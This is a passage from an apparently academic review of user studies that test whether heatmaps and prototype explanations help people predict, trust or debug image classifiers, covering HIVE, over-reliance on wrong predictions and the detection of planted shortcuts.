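*VisionLogic* (2025) used the same protocol to test its own concept-based method, ACE and CRAFT, with 531 recruits from Prolific, of whom 465 passed the screening. It also raises a statistical objection to the earlier work. The reported significance levels come from analysis of variance, which assumes that the scores in each group are roughly normally distributed and equally spread out, and the earlier work did not report checking this. The assumption is doubtful when one group's scores are near 100 per cent and have little room to vary upwards.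 A difference as large as CRAFT's in the husky scenario would probably remain significant under any reasonable test, but some of the smaller effects for the leaves might not.

### A map that contains the answer

When people fail to predict a classifier from its heatmaps, the attribution method may be poor, or they may be poor at reading heatmaps. An experiment that uses only real methods cannot easily distinguish these explanations, so Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, added a synthetic "oracle" map, drawn by simple rules to reveal as much of the answer as possible.

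They recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and gave them two tasks. In the first, participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One worked reasonably well, but the other had been trained on mislabelled data and actually detected cars, vans and trucks. After studying 32 examples, participants judged which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 new photographs. In the second task, they saw a photograph, one network's output for it and a copy with a large blurred rectangle, and predicted whether the blur would change the output.

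In the first task, if the network had detected a bus or train, the oracle map highlighted a vehicle, or an arbitrary rectangle if there was no vehicle. If the network had not detected one, the map highlighted some other object. When both networks gave the same output, the more confident one got the brighter highlight. The difference between the two maps therefore always revealed the right answer. In the second task, the map highlighted a vehicle or rectangle for positive outputs. For negative outputs, it showed random speckle to convey that blurring would not turn a "no" into a "yes".

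One group saw no heatmaps. The other six saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or oracle maps, either only with the study examples or also during the test.

| Heatmaps | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, study only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, study only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, study only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, study and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
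| Grad-CAM, study and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, study and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The closest to significance was in choosing the better network, where participants who had SmoothGrad maps in view during the test did 19 points worse (p = 0.010, corrected threshold 0.0083).

With about six people per group, the study could only have detected very large effects, so it doesn't show that heatmaps are useless for these tasks. The oracle result is informative even without a comparison between groups, because people who had the answer to every question encoded in front of them still got a quarter of the questions wrong. Nobody had told them the code, and they interpreted it in very different ways, a problem that a better attribution algorithm would not solve. One participant,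 who had seen the oracle maps only while studying, decided that the better network looked for "long horizontal smears".

Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the networks in their own words, and conclude that explanations made the descriptions more accurate. That is true of the oracle map in the first task, where 41.7 per cent of the people who had it mentioned false alarms on cars and other vehicles, compared with 16.7 per cent of those without heatmaps and 12.5 per cent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In the second task, people without heatmaps did better. Of this group, 83.3 per cent described the simple pattern that blurring never changed a negative output, compared with 33.3 per cent of those with the oracle and 12.5 per cent of those with real attribution maps. Some Grad-CAM users instead proposed theories about streaks of colour or the angle of the vehicle. The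 groups are tiny (83.3 per cent is five people out of six), but the difference is large, and Alqaraawi and colleagues had the same worry, that a heatmap can distract people from a pattern they would otherwise have seen.

### When people already look in the right place

A heatmap can teach people which parts of an image a model relies on only if they don't already know. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, studied a case where people probably did already know. Their model, YOLOv5s, had to find vehicles in unusual driving scenes. It is an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects it finds instead of giving the whole image one label.

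Sixty-eight people aged 18 to 30 predicted which vehicles the detector would find and which other objects it would mistake for vehicles. They also judged whether covering part of a detected vehicle with noise would change the output. In a training phase, they then saw 32 images with the detector's hits, misses and false alarms marked in different colours. Half of the participants could also switch to heatmaps. Afterwards, everyone repeated the two tasks on new images.

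Training made both groups better at predicting false alarms and the effect of covering part of a vehicle, but the group with heatmaps did not improve significantly more on any measure. Neither group became better at predicting which vehicles the detector would miss. That would have been the most useful thing to learn, since a missed vehicle is the dangerous error, but a heatmap has nothing to highlight for an object that the detector did not find. Participants also stopped assuming that the detector performed as they did, but their new view of its performance was no more accurate.

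Qi and colleagues tracked participants' eye movements, which suggest a reason. People looked at much the same places during training whether or not they had heatmaps. The researchers then ran the deletion test on the record of where people looked, treating it as a saliency map. It scored about as well as the real heatmaps, and the two sets of scores were correlated across images (r = 0.79 for the first task). People searching for a car look at the car, which is also what the detector uses, so a heatmap that highlights the car shows them nothing new.

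This fits the results for the huskies and wolves, where the heatmaps worked because the classifier relied on the background, and people would not have looked there. It may also partly explain the difficulty with the foxes, if participants were already comparing ears and snouts. On this reading, heatmaps help most when the location of the evidence is surprising and is enough to identify the evidence. Qi and colleagues did not vary how surprising the location was. An experiment that did would test this better than comparing studies with different models and tasks.

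### Language models in place of participants

Colin and colleagues spent about 50 dollars testing each method in each scenario, which is cheap for research on people but too expensive for comparing hundreds of variants. *ConSim* (2025) therefore replaced the human Meta-predictor with a large language model. Its classifiers sort texts, for example by profession or emotion. The language model receives a description of the task, possibly with some general explanations of the classifier, followed by examples with the classifier's outputs and explanations. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts that come without explanations.

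Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the experiment with newer language models and added two kinds of explanation, words highlighted by LIME and short written justifications. The overall ranking of the concept-based methods was similar to that in *ConSim*, but explanations of every kind changed the predictions very little. They slightly improved predictions with three of the four language models and made them slightly worse with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

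The reason seems to be that the language models were mostly solving the classification task themselves. On several datasets, a language model given only the class names and no examples predicted more than 70 per cent of the classifier's outputs. Poché and colleagues had used Colin and colleagues' safeguard of ensuring that the classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so always giving the true label would score 50 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, the language model must have made at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. Explicitly instructing the language models to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

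*ConSim* tried to block this route by renaming the classes "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on, so that the language model would have to infer their meaning from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues show that renaming the classes brings leakage back, even though the explanations are hidden at test. They created a dummy explanation that only attached the real name of the class to each example, for instance "surgeon" to Class_0. The dummy contains no information about how the classifier works, but it outscored every real concept method. They recommend including such a dummy in any test with renamed classes, and using more of the classifier's errors as test items.

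Explanations helped most clearly with texts labelled by emotion, where the classifier was weak and the labels were close in meaning, such as anger and annoyance. The fox classes were also similar, but explanations did not help there. Poché and colleagues think explanations had more room to help with the emotion texts because the language models could not easily solve the task on their own. The difference between words and pixels may also matter, since a highlighted word shows the reader both where the evidence is and what it is.

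## Telling correct predictions from wrong ones: the HIVE framework

People who use a classifier need to decide whether to believe its output. They seldom need to predict it, because it is already on the screen. Seven of the Merlin users wanted explanations to help them make this decision. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) designed *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), a set of experiments built around it. Sunnie Kim, the first author, later led the Merlin interviews.

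### Two tasks without class names

In the agreement task, participants see a photograph and the explanation for one prediction, then rate on a four-point scale how confident they are that the prediction is right or wrong. Each participant judged ten photographs, five of which the classifier had classified correctly.

In the distinction task, participants see four explanations for the same photograph, each for a different class, and pick the one for the correct class. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The four classes are the classifier's top four if it classified the photograph correctly, and otherwise its top three plus the true class. Kim and colleagues treated this as their main task because even participants who tend to approve of any explanation have to choose one of the four.

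Participants never saw the names of the predicted classes, because with names anyone could match "school bus" to a photograph of a school bus and ignore the heatmap. Most of the studies also used CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species that few lay people can tell apart; the rest used ImageNet. Without class names, a comparison group that saw no explanations would have had no basis for their answers, so Kim and colleagues compared their results with chance. HIVE can therefore test whether people can get useful information from an explanation, but not whether adding one to an ordinary display improves their decisions.

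They tested Grad-CAM and three models that produce their own explanations:

- BagNet collects evidence for each class from small patches of the image. Each class gets a heatmap, and the class whose heatmap has the highest total wins.
- ProtoPNet matches regions of the photograph to prototypes from training photographs, as in the Merlin mock-ups. It learns ten per species and adds up the weighted similarities.
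- ProtoTree puts prototypes at the nodes of a decision tree and checks at each node whether the photograph contains something similar.

The original ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explanations overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so Kim and colleagues reduced ProtoPNet's explanations to pairs of matching image regions. In ProtoTree's distinction task, they had participants make only the last two decisions on a path of up to ten. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of 19 studies. The networks they tested date from 2021 or earlier, with accuracies from 67 to 82 per cent.

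### What people accepted and what they picked

| Explanation and images | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class picked, model right | Correct class picked, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |
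| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

On average, participants in the agreement task found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. With Grad-CAM on birds, they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. With right and wrong predictions weighted equally, participants' accuracy was between 51 and 60 per cent in all six studies, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

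Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. The evidence that participants trusted wrong predictions is solid, but showing that the explanations caused this trust would require a comparison group, which the study lacked. The explanations may have persuaded people, or people who know nothing about birds may mostly accept a classifier's predictions anyway. In another version of the task, participants also saw three example photographs of the predicted class. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points for Grad-CAM and 7.1 for BagNet, but mostly because participants accepted more of the correct predictions.

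In the distinction task, overall accuracy averaged about 40 per cent, with results ranging from 26 to 71 per cent. Grad-CAM seems to do very well on birds when the model is right, but falls to chance when it is wrong. The supplementary material for *HIVE* suggests a possible explanation. The four heatmaps for each photograph shared one colour scale, which preserved the differences in intensity between them. If the class the classifier predicts tends to have the reddest map, a participant who always picks the reddest map will do well when the classifier is right and badly when it is wrong.

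Participants' other answers fit this reading. Kim and colleagues also asked them which class the model had predicted. When the model misclassified a bird, Grad-CAM users identified its prediction 53.6 per cent of the time and the true species only 26.4 per cent of the time. They could partly read the model's preference from the maps, but its ordinary output already shows that preference. With BagNet, the reddest map belongs to the predicted class by design, yet participants identified that class for only 50.4 per cent of the birds the model got right and 30.0 per cent of those it got wrong.

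One reason is that maps for different classes can look very similar. When the ImageNet classifier was right, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay on the object in 95 per cent of cases for the true class and 93 per cent for the runner-up. For birds, where participants did better, the figures were 92 and 74 per cent. Within the studies, though, these localisation scores had almost no relation to participants' answers. Telling participants the true class of the ImageNet photograph slightly lowered their accuracy on photographs the model had classified correctly. Kim and colleagues suspect that the class name led people to choose the map that outlined the object best, and so to judge the maps by their plausibility.

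The ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results in the last columns of the table cover only photographs that the models classified correctly, so they can't show whether prototypes help people identify the correct class when the model is wrong. ProtoTree's low score doesn't seem to come from confusion about decision trees, since participants correctly answered 86.5 per cent of warm-up questions about a simple tree for fruit. A bigger problem was that people's judgements of similarity often differed from the models'. The correlation between people's ratings and ProtoTree's scores was 0.06. The evidence of a mismatch is weaker for ProtoPNet. Its rank correlation was −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, where a negative number means agreement. Neither was significant, but the published p-values match a test on ten points, which could easily miss a moderate relationship.

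### The price of giving up explanations

Participants still wanted explanations. At the end of each study, they said how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. On average, it had to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as learning about birds, 8.2 for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for self-driving cars.

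Part of the premium probably reflects a demand for accuracy itself, not the value that people place on explanations. One participant wrote, "The higher the risk, the more accurate I need it to be". In the six agreement studies in the table above, the accuracy that people demanded for the high-risk case totalled between 84 and 89 per cent, however accurate the explained model was. BagNet on ImageNet, the least accurate model, had the largest premium at 17.5 points. The distinction studies show this pattern less clearly, but it makes sense that people would have a minimum standard in mind for a self-driving car. The question was also hypothetical, and people answered it after a task in which the explanations had helped them little. Their ratings of their own understanding were between "fair" and "good", and fell slightly once they learned their scores.

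### Accepting or rejecting a named prediction

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used a design closer to ordinary practice, with the comparison group that HIVE lacks. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the label from a ResNet-34 network and the network's confidence in it, and answered yes or no to whether the label was right. Before each question they read a short definition of the class and saw three typical photographs. One group got nothing more. The others also saw one of the following:

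- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the class's score highest;
- a map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object and knows nothing about the classifier;
- the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network found most similar to the input.

The photographs came from ImageNet or from Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds. A third of the photographs were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the network fail. The table covers the unaltered photographs, half of which the network had misclassified.

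| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet: right accepted | ImageNet: wrong accepted | Dogs: right accepted | Dogs: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Eye-catching object | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Similar training photographs | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

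Without any explanation, people accepted 58.3 per cent of the wrong dog labels, close to HIVE's 60 per cent. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but much of what Kim and colleagues found may be ordinary deference to a machine on a subject people know little about. Extremal Perturbation and the similar photographs each raised over-reliance for dog images by about nine points. Across all dog images, including the adversarial ones, people shown either explanation were significantly less accurate (56.7 and 57.2 per cent) than people shown none (61.7 per cent). Nguyen and colleagues point out that a heatmap often covers a large part of the dog without singling out a distinguishing feature, while the similar photographs may show a breed almost identical to the true one.

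On ImageNet, the same photographs were the most useful explanation. People who saw them averaged 76.1 per cent accuracy over all images, against 72.4 per cent without explanations and 72.6 per cent with Grad-CAM. Anyone can see that a bird without the bright blue and orange of the lorikeets beside it is probably not a lorikeet. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar photographs scored 76.7 per cent and the five who saw Grad-CAM scored 68.0 per cent.

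Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how the groups would do if right and wrong predictions occurred as often as they do in the full datasets, and heatmaps look better on this measure. A simple rule that accepts any ImageNet label with a confidence of at least 0.55 is right 80.8 per cent of the time. People with confidence scores alone reached 84.8 per cent, and those with heatmaps up to 88.8 per cent. Most of the gain from heatmaps must come from photographs that the network classified correctly with high confidence, since these make up most of the dataset. People accepted 92.2 per cent of them without a heatmap and 98.0 per cent with Grad-CAM. Maps of the eye-catching object beat the rule by a similar margin, although they contain no information about the classifier. The heatmaps seem to have reassured people about labels that were right anyway. For dogs, the same rule scored 81.1 per cent,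 and only the group with similar photographs did better, at 82.9 per cent.

### What each design can show

Nguyen and colleagues used a comparison group, so they could measure how an explanation changes people's decisions. But a participant who knows what a lorikeet looks like can reject the label without looking at the heatmap, and on ImageNet such knowledge could hide an explanation's effect. HIVE hides the class names so that participants can't rely on this knowledge. This makes the experiment much less like the situation it is meant to represent, since real users nearly always see the label.

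The distinction task is further from real use than the agreement task. Users of a bird app don't see explanations for three rejected species, and they aren't told that one of the four candidates is correct. Since participants can't answer "none of these", the task can't measure whether people would notice that a classifier has failed altogether. It does show whether people can see and use differences between the explanations for competing classes. The agreement task and yes-or-no questions can't separate this ability from a habit of saying yes.

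None of these tasks shows whether people have learned how a classifier works, because they can see the explanation while they answer. The Meta-predictor experiments remove the explanation for that reason. The participants also were not professionals with something at stake, so over-reliance among doctors, for example, has to be studied separately.

### Criticism and an alternative protocol

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticise how HIVE evaluates models that use prototypes. They object to its rating scales because people differ in what they mean by "somewhat similar". They also object to the rectangles that mark each prototype. A rectangle can cover far more than the area to which the model responds, so a prototype that matches a piece of background may appear to contain part of the bird. Finally, they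 object that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides their activation values, although ProtoPNet adds those values up to reach its decision.

The HIVE supplement had already given reasons for some of these choices. Kim and colleagues removed the scores and shuffled the prototypes because they wanted people's own judgement of what looks similar, which the model's scores or ranking would have influenced. They limited the classes because nobody can review explanations for 200 species. These choices make sense for a study of similarity, but they weaken the distinction result, since participants had to choose between ProtoPNet's classes without the scores the model uses to decide. The objection to ratings matters less for the main findings, because the distinction task asks for a choice and the acceptance rates in the agreement task depend only on which half of the scale a person used. The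 criticism of prototypes doesn't affect the Grad-CAM and BagNet results.

Davoodi and colleagues replaced the ratings with three experiments based on choices and outlined the area where activation exceeded 70 per cent instead of drawing a rectangle. They tested six prototype models, with the concept method ACE as a baseline, on birds, cars and a small set of cats and dogs.

1. People saw prototypes from two methods and chose the one that better marked an identifying part of the subject. In a second version they could also answer "both" or "none". They found 95.2 per cent of the prototypes from a model called TesNet acceptable, 89.6 per cent of ProtoTree's and 65.5 per cent of ProtoPNet's.
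2. People judged in the same way whether a prototype and the matching region of a new photograph showed the same thing. No method did well. TesNet was best with 43.0 per cent, followed by ProtoPNet with 40.4 per cent.
3. People saw a model's ten most active prototypes, each with a relative confidence and a class number, and guessed the model's prediction. They were right 96.0 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet and at least 85 per cent for three of the other four models. The exception was ProtoPool, at 48.8 per cent, whose prototypes each belong to several classes.

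The similarity experiment supports HIVE. Even without rating scales or rectangles, people mostly failed to see the resemblance that these models rely on. The third experiment used a much easier task than HIVE did, which may explain why its result seems to contradict HIVE's 54.5 per cent for ProtoPNet. Participants could answer without looking at a bird, by finding the class number that occurred most often with high confidence. The experiment also used only photographs for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision, and participants had to say what the model had predicted, not whether the prediction was right. Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out because its tree didn't suit their design, and they considered HIVE's tasks adequate for it.

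How well prototypes score also depends on what people are asked. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), people who saw prototypes from everyday ImageNet classes could name the class 98 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet and 55 per cent for ProtoTree, the reverse of the order that Davoodi and colleagues found. But they considered only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class.

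### Tests on newer models

Later studies have repeated the agreement task with new kinds of explanation, and participants still accept many wrong predictions. In *EPIC*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) tested a method that adds prototypes to an existing network, with 60 people per dataset. Participants accepted 55 per cent of wrong predictions on ImageNet and 71 per cent on birds. For an earlier method, *InfoDisent* (2024), the figures were 45 and 57 per cent. The paper also lists figures for Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet, but these come from HIVE, which used different participants and a different platform, so they are not a replication.

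Other recent work uses HIVE's multiple-choice format for easier questions. For *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people chose which of four regions in a photograph matched a prototype. They were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 60 and 52 per cent for two other methods. In *ProDG* (2026), participants chose between an explanation based on the model's top classes and one based on random classes, and did better than chance on ImageNet. Success at either task shows that people can recognise what an explanation depicts. They need to do this before they can judge a prediction, but neither task tests whether they can judge one.

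A pilot study by Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, comes closest to repeating HIVE. They gave 33 people both HIVE tasks with bird images, using explanations from Grad-CAM and three part-based vision transformers, including their own, IsoPartFormer.

| Explanation | Distinction, all photographs (chance 25%) | Agreement, right and wrong weighted equally (chance 50%) |
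|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 50.8% |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 53.4% |

The distinction scores are similar to those of 2021. Grad-CAM did better in the agreement task than in HIVE, and people rejected 57.1 per cent of its wrong predictions, compared with 32.8 per cent for birds in the older study. But each person judged only three photographs per method and task, and the 95 per cent interval for Grad-CAM's score of 64.6 runs from 56 to 73. The improvement may therefore not reappear in the larger study that Tomczyk and colleagues are running. PDiscoFormer's explanations led people to accept 76 per cent of its wrong predictions.

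Tomczyk and colleagues also found a reason why even careful readers might fail with such explanations. In a vision transformer, the features at each patch include information from the rest of the image. When the researchers restricted each highlighted region to its own pixels, accuracy on birds fell by 33 points for PDiscoFormer and by 82 for ProtoViT, so much of the evidence had come from outside the highlighted regions. They designed IsoPartFormer so that each part's score depends on that part alone. Its users predicted the model's choice most accurately, at 51.5 per cent, but their 53.4 per cent in the agreement task was barely better than guessing. If a classifier mistakes one tern for another because their bodies look alike, an accurate explanation of its reasoning may still convince a person who can't tell terns apart.

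## Using heatmaps to find shortcuts and errors in a model

People who build or buy a classifier can also use heatmaps to check whether it has learned the task or a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. When the test images contain the same shortcut, test accuracy won't reveal it, but a heatmap might if it is faithful to the model and someone notices that it looks wrong.

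### The snow classifier

The best-known example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. Ribeiro and colleagues made the classifier bad on purpose, to test whether explanations would lead people to distrust it. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Singh's slides for a talk on this work, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, show a row of the classifier's predictions with the words "Only 1 mistake!" before revealing that it relied on the snow.

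The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations, eight of them correct. The two errors were a husky in snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

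| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations. Some students might have become suspicious just from looking at the same ten photographs again. Twelve had already thought of snow before seeing the explanations. The shortcut was also easy to spot, because both errors pointed to it. Colin and colleagues later found that heatmaps helped most with a classifier of the same kind.

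### Planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested which faults heatmaps can expose. They planted faults in the training data, the network's weights, and the images the network receives after training, then compared the resulting maps with those from fault-free networks.

Heatmaps worked best when the shortcut was in the background. Adebayo and colleagues pasted all the birds in a training set onto sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then labelled empty skies "bird" and empty forests "dog" with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared the network's heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the background, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Thirteen of 15 attribution methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored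 below 0.08. On a looser standard, which weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background, all 15 scored at least 0.78.

Wrong labels were much harder to find. The researchers flipped 10 per cent of the training labels, then compared the map for a mislabelled image with the map from a network trained on the right label. The two maps had a similarity of between 0.73 and 0.99, presumably because the animal is in the same place whatever its label. Maps for unfamiliar images could also look normal. When a network trained on handwritten digits was given pictures of clothing, its gradient maps resembled those of a network trained on clothing (a similarity of 0.70). However, the two networks' rankings of the pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

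Fifty-four people, most of them with machine learning experience, then acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw dog photographs, each with the predicted breed and a heatmap, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the classifier was ready for customers. One classifier worked properly. Another had learned to associate each of ten breeds with a background, such as Great Pyrenees with snow and pugs with a highway. The other conditions were a network with a reset top layer, a network trained on random labels, and a properly working network tested on breeds absent from its training data.

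Participants rejected these last three, but mostly because they could see that the labels were wrong. They had no such help with the shortcut, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the labels would mostly have been right. Their mean ratings were as follows:

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
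| Relies on background | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people rated the shortcut classifier more than 1.5 points below the sound one, and most said that the map did not highlight the part they expected. These two kinds of map probably helped people notice the problem, although Adebayo and colleagues stress that people were unsure about the shortcut classifier and did not reject it as firmly as the other faulty classifiers. Integrated Gradients maps did not help, and people who saw them slightly preferred the shortcut classifier. Because everyone saw heatmaps, the study can't show how many people would have become suspicious just from seeing one breed after another against the same scenery.

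### When nobody has mentioned the shortcut

The quality testers were looking at pictures that contained the shortcut, but a developer who doesn't know what to look for may never open one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The hand network sorts X-rays into five stages of bone development. The researchers added a signal to the training images of one stage, either a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

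They confirmed that a network relied on the signal by adding it to new images. For a signal that goes with class j, the spurious score is

P(the network predicts j once the signal is added)

taken over images that the network had assigned to some other class. They treated a score above 0.85 as reliance. A network counted as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. They then compared heatmaps, using the same similarity measure as in 2020. These are the results for the tag:

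| Comparison | Hands: gradient | Hands: Guided Backpropagation | Dogs: gradient | Dogs: Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image: shortcut network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Tagged image: sound network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Clean image: shortcut network's map and sound network's map | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

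A developer who suspects the tag can't conclude that the network relies on it just because the map highlights it. The maps do mark the tag when the network uses it (first row), but they also mark it when the network ignores it (second row). On the dog photographs, the gradient map of the network that ignores the tag matched the tag better than the shortcut network's did.

The third row represents a developer who has only clean images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this developer. The Guided Backpropagation results fit that conclusion, since the maps hardly differ between the two networks. The gradient results fit it less well, because the maps have a similarity score of 0.37, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb. But the developer has no sound version of the network to compare with, and the score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the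 maps of two sound networks differ.

The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. For the hand images, the maps matched the blurred region with scores of only 0.13 to 0.21. These scores need some caution, because the appendix also gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) criticises this way of scoring and proposes another. By the new measure, explanations often contained substantial information about a network's dependence on a shortcut, but in a form that people often can't perceive. That information would be much more useful to someone writing a program to screen heatmaps than to someone looking at them.

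Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier. They warned one group that it might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the other. Some participants saw only predictions, some saw SmoothGrad maps, and some saw the training images that most influenced a prediction. Others saw TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept defined by example images. The table gives the median ratings of the classifier with the shortcut, again out of 5.

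| Shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the classifier, and with a warning, only the TCAV group did. People with SmoothGrad maps were a little more hesitant than people with predictions alone, and they gave the sound classifier a 4. The warning did not change their median, which is surprising if people struggle mainly because they don't know what to look for. The user study therefore only weakly supports the distinction between known and unknown shortcuts, at least for heatmaps. The way heatmaps work is a better argument for it.

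### Why suspicion matters

A heatmap can only mark what is in the image. If one X-ray in a hundred has a hospital tag, a developer who opens 20 at random has an 18 per cent chance of seeing a tag. The map must also explain the right class. If the tag goes with "pre-puberty", a map for another class may not mark it. A developer who suspects the tag can choose a tagged image and the class that goes with it, as Adebayo and colleagues recommend, but one who doesn't suspect it will see it marked only by chance.

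The shortcut must also appear in a particular part of the image, as snow and tags do. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which type of scanner had taken the X-ray, and a scanner may affect only the contrast or grain of the whole image. Finally, the viewer has to know that the highlighted feature is irrelevant. Snow behind a wolf is obviously irrelevant, but a shadow at the edge of a lung may be a sign of disease.

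A developer who already suspects that the network relies on the tag also has less need for a heatmap. They can paste the tag onto a few hundred X-rays and count how many predictions change. This is the spurious score, and it measures reliance directly, whereas a heatmap may highlight a tag that the network ignores. A heatmap could therefore be most useful for suggesting a possible shortcut that nobody had thought of.

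### Practitioners looking for bugs

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, observed 18 machine-learning practitioners as they looked for possible bugs in a model. The team's software let the practitioners examine the model and let the team study how they did so. In the study's fictional scenario, an intern has left behind a network that recognises ten species of bird, and the company wants to know whether it is ready to deploy.

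The researchers had planted several bugs. Every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training photograph did, so the network made mistakes when a woodpecker sat somewhere else. The pine grosbeaks in the training set were red males, so the network confused the yellow females with American goldfinches. It recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, which caused no errors because the test photographs of mergansers also showed water.

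The software showed SmoothGrad heatmaps for individual photographs and a summary of the whole dataset. For the summary, crowd workers named the features that the heatmaps highlighted, and the software counted how often each feature occurred with each prediction. For example, "cactus" appeared beside "gila woodpecker". Other pages listed which species the network confused, described the birds' real field marks and let users search for a feature.

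In one-hour sessions, practitioners found 3.5 bugs on average, and some experienced ones found up to seven. A bug counted in full only if the practitioner also proposed a suitable remedy. Three people with long experience in computer vision found fewer than two, because they didn't want to look for bugs in the network's features. The researchers brought up four specific failures after letting each person explore freely, so the averages include some help.

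Nearly everyone started from the network's errors and did not think to look for correct predictions made for the wrong reason unless prompted. Some found such cases by accident when they opened heatmaps of correct predictions to compare with the wrong ones. Others read the summary and wondered why it listed "water". The summary makes finding these cases depend less on luck because it covers many more images than a person would open. But it can list only features that heatmaps mark and crowd workers can name, which would exclude blur.

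The heatmaps also misled some participants. Several assumed that whatever a map marked on a correctly classified bird must be a proper feature, which is how shortcuts go unnoticed. Some settled on a theory after a few images and never checked it. One participant decided that the network relied on colour for most species, found this confirmed in more images and stopped looking for other explanations. Balayn and colleagues had no group that worked without explanations, so their study describes how practitioners use heatmaps but does not measure how many more bugs they find with them.

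### Chest X-rays from three hospital sites

A shortcut is a fault in the whole model, but hospitals also need to know whether an individual finding is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps can flag individual errors after a classifier has moved to a new hospital.

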